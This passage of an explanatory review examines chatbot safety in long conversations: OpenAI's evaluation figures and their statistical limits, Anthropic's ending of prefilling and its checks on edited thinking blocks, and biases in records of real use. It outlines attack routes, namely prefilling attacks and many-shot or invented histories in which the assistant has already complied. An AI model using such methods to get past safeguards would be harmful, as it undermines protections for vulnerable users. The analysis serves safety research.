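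*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) gave the first figures. An automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm rated 91% of the updated GPT-5's responses acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI tested long conversations separately, using realistic scenarios chosen because they were likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable.

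Choosing hard cases makes it difficult to apply the 95% figure to ordinary use. Typical long conversations are probably easier, so the real failure rate could be lower. But choosing cases in which an older model failed can exaggerate an improvement. If a model fails at random in 20% of attempts and a tester keeps only the failures, running the same model on them again will produce acceptable answers 80% of the time. OpenAI didn't describe its selection in enough detail to show whether this happened.

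It also didn't specify whether reliability refers to single replies or whole conversations. If each reply had an independent 95% chance of being acceptable, a conversation of 50 replies would have about an 8% chance of having no failures. A system in which 95% of whole conversations had no failures would be far safer.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further progress in long conversations. In internal tests, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Without the starting rates, these figures don't show how many failures remain, because a rise from 20% to 30% and one from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%.

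The 2026 tests also covered requests that look ordinary in isolation but become worrying in light of earlier messages. A longer history gives the model information it needs to respond safely to these requests, and deleting the history would make the danger harder to recognise. In the 2025 example, by contrast, the danger was clear from the start and the model's response to it got worse.

OpenAI extended this to separate conversations with safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only in serious cases. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The average summary scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Like the one-sentence summaries that worked well in Huang and colleagues' tests, these notes keep information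 from earlier messages without keeping the full text. However, OpenAI changed the model's training at the same time, so its results don't show how much the summaries contributed.

### The end of prefilling in newer Claude models

Anthropic used to encourage developers to write the opening of Claude's replies. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called this a powerful technique for skipping introductions, enforcing a data format or keeping Claude in character during role play.

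Anthropic's newer models no longer support prefilling, so a request that ends with a partly written reply returns an error. The company's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record this change for Claude Opus 4.6, launched on February 5, 2026. Its *Prompting best practices* lists the same restriction for all Claude models from version 4.6 onwards and for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic says it made the change because the models are now capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses of prefilling no longer need it. The guide recommends alternatives for these uses. For example, it advises making a clear request in the user's message instead of using prefilling to get around unnecessary refusals. The guide does not give safety as a reason for the change.

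Whatever the motive, the change blocks the kind of prefilling attack that worked so well on Claude Sonnet 4. It doesn't show that newer models would recover from a harmful opening, and outside researchers can no longer run the standard prefilling test to find out.

Developers can still supply assistant messages earlier in the conversation, so they can use many-shot prompts and invented histories in which the assistant has already complied. For replies that were cut off, Anthropic suggests quoting the end of the old reply in a new user message and asking Claude to continue. This moves the text from the model's turn to the user's, where Li, Zhen and colleagues found in their tests that the same words had far less effect.

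A later change partly limits editing of the history. Newer models return their reasoning in thinking blocks, which developers send back with the next request. Starting with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic's system checks whether anything before such a block has changed. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes the same check. For accounts created since August 31, 2026, sending back a block after changing the conversation before it causes an error by default, but developers can choose to have the affected blocks dropped instead. The check therefore protects the link between the reasoning and the conversation that produced it, but doesn't prevent all edits to the history. Anthropic gives no safety reason for this change either.

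### Why records of real use can't isolate length

Reports of harm from chatbots often involve long conversations, and Salmani and Lewis note that the harmful reply is rarely the first. That pattern would appear even if length had no effect. Suppose every reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, wherever it comes in the conversation. A conversation with 5 replies has a 0.5% chance of containing a harmful one, and a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance. In the 200-reply conversations that contain a harmful reply, the first one comes after the fifth reply about 97% of the time.

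One cited case is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew after users reported that it had repeatedly recommended restricting calories. Tessa followed prewritten rules and was not a generative language model. Bad advice late in a conversation can therefore have causes other than a model's response to a growing context.

The people in long conversations also differ from those in short ones. A user who accepts a refusal may leave after two messages, while one who is determined or in distress may continue for hours. Comparing the second reply with the hundredth therefore also compares different users and requests. Following a single person doesn't remove the problem, because that person may become more insistent or distressed during the conversation.

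The subject can change too. A conversation that begins with homework may not reach self-harm until message 80. If the model responds badly at that point, it might have responded just as badly had self-harm come up in the first message.

The way companies find cases adds another bias. OpenAI estimates that only about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so even if a detector caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, less than a third of the messages it flagged would be real cases. Long conversations may also be easier to flag because they contain more evidence, so a collection of detected failures could contain too many of them even if short conversations failed just as often. Lawsuits and news reports are selected even more strongly, since they start from serious harm.

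The system may also change during a conversation. OpenAI has moved sensitive conversations from one model to another, so a single conversation may contain replies from more than one model. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature that summarises older parts of a conversation, so a user may see hundreds of messages while the model receives a much shorter context.

A company with access to real conversations could replay them to separate some of these causes. Keeping the model and the user's last message fixed, it could compare replies given the full history, no history, harmless text of the same length, and the full history with any unsafe answers replaced by refusals. The no-history comparison would work only for messages that make sense alone, which were about a third of those in Huang and colleagues' data. The company would also need to handle privacy carefully, since the most informative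 conversations are among the most sensitive.
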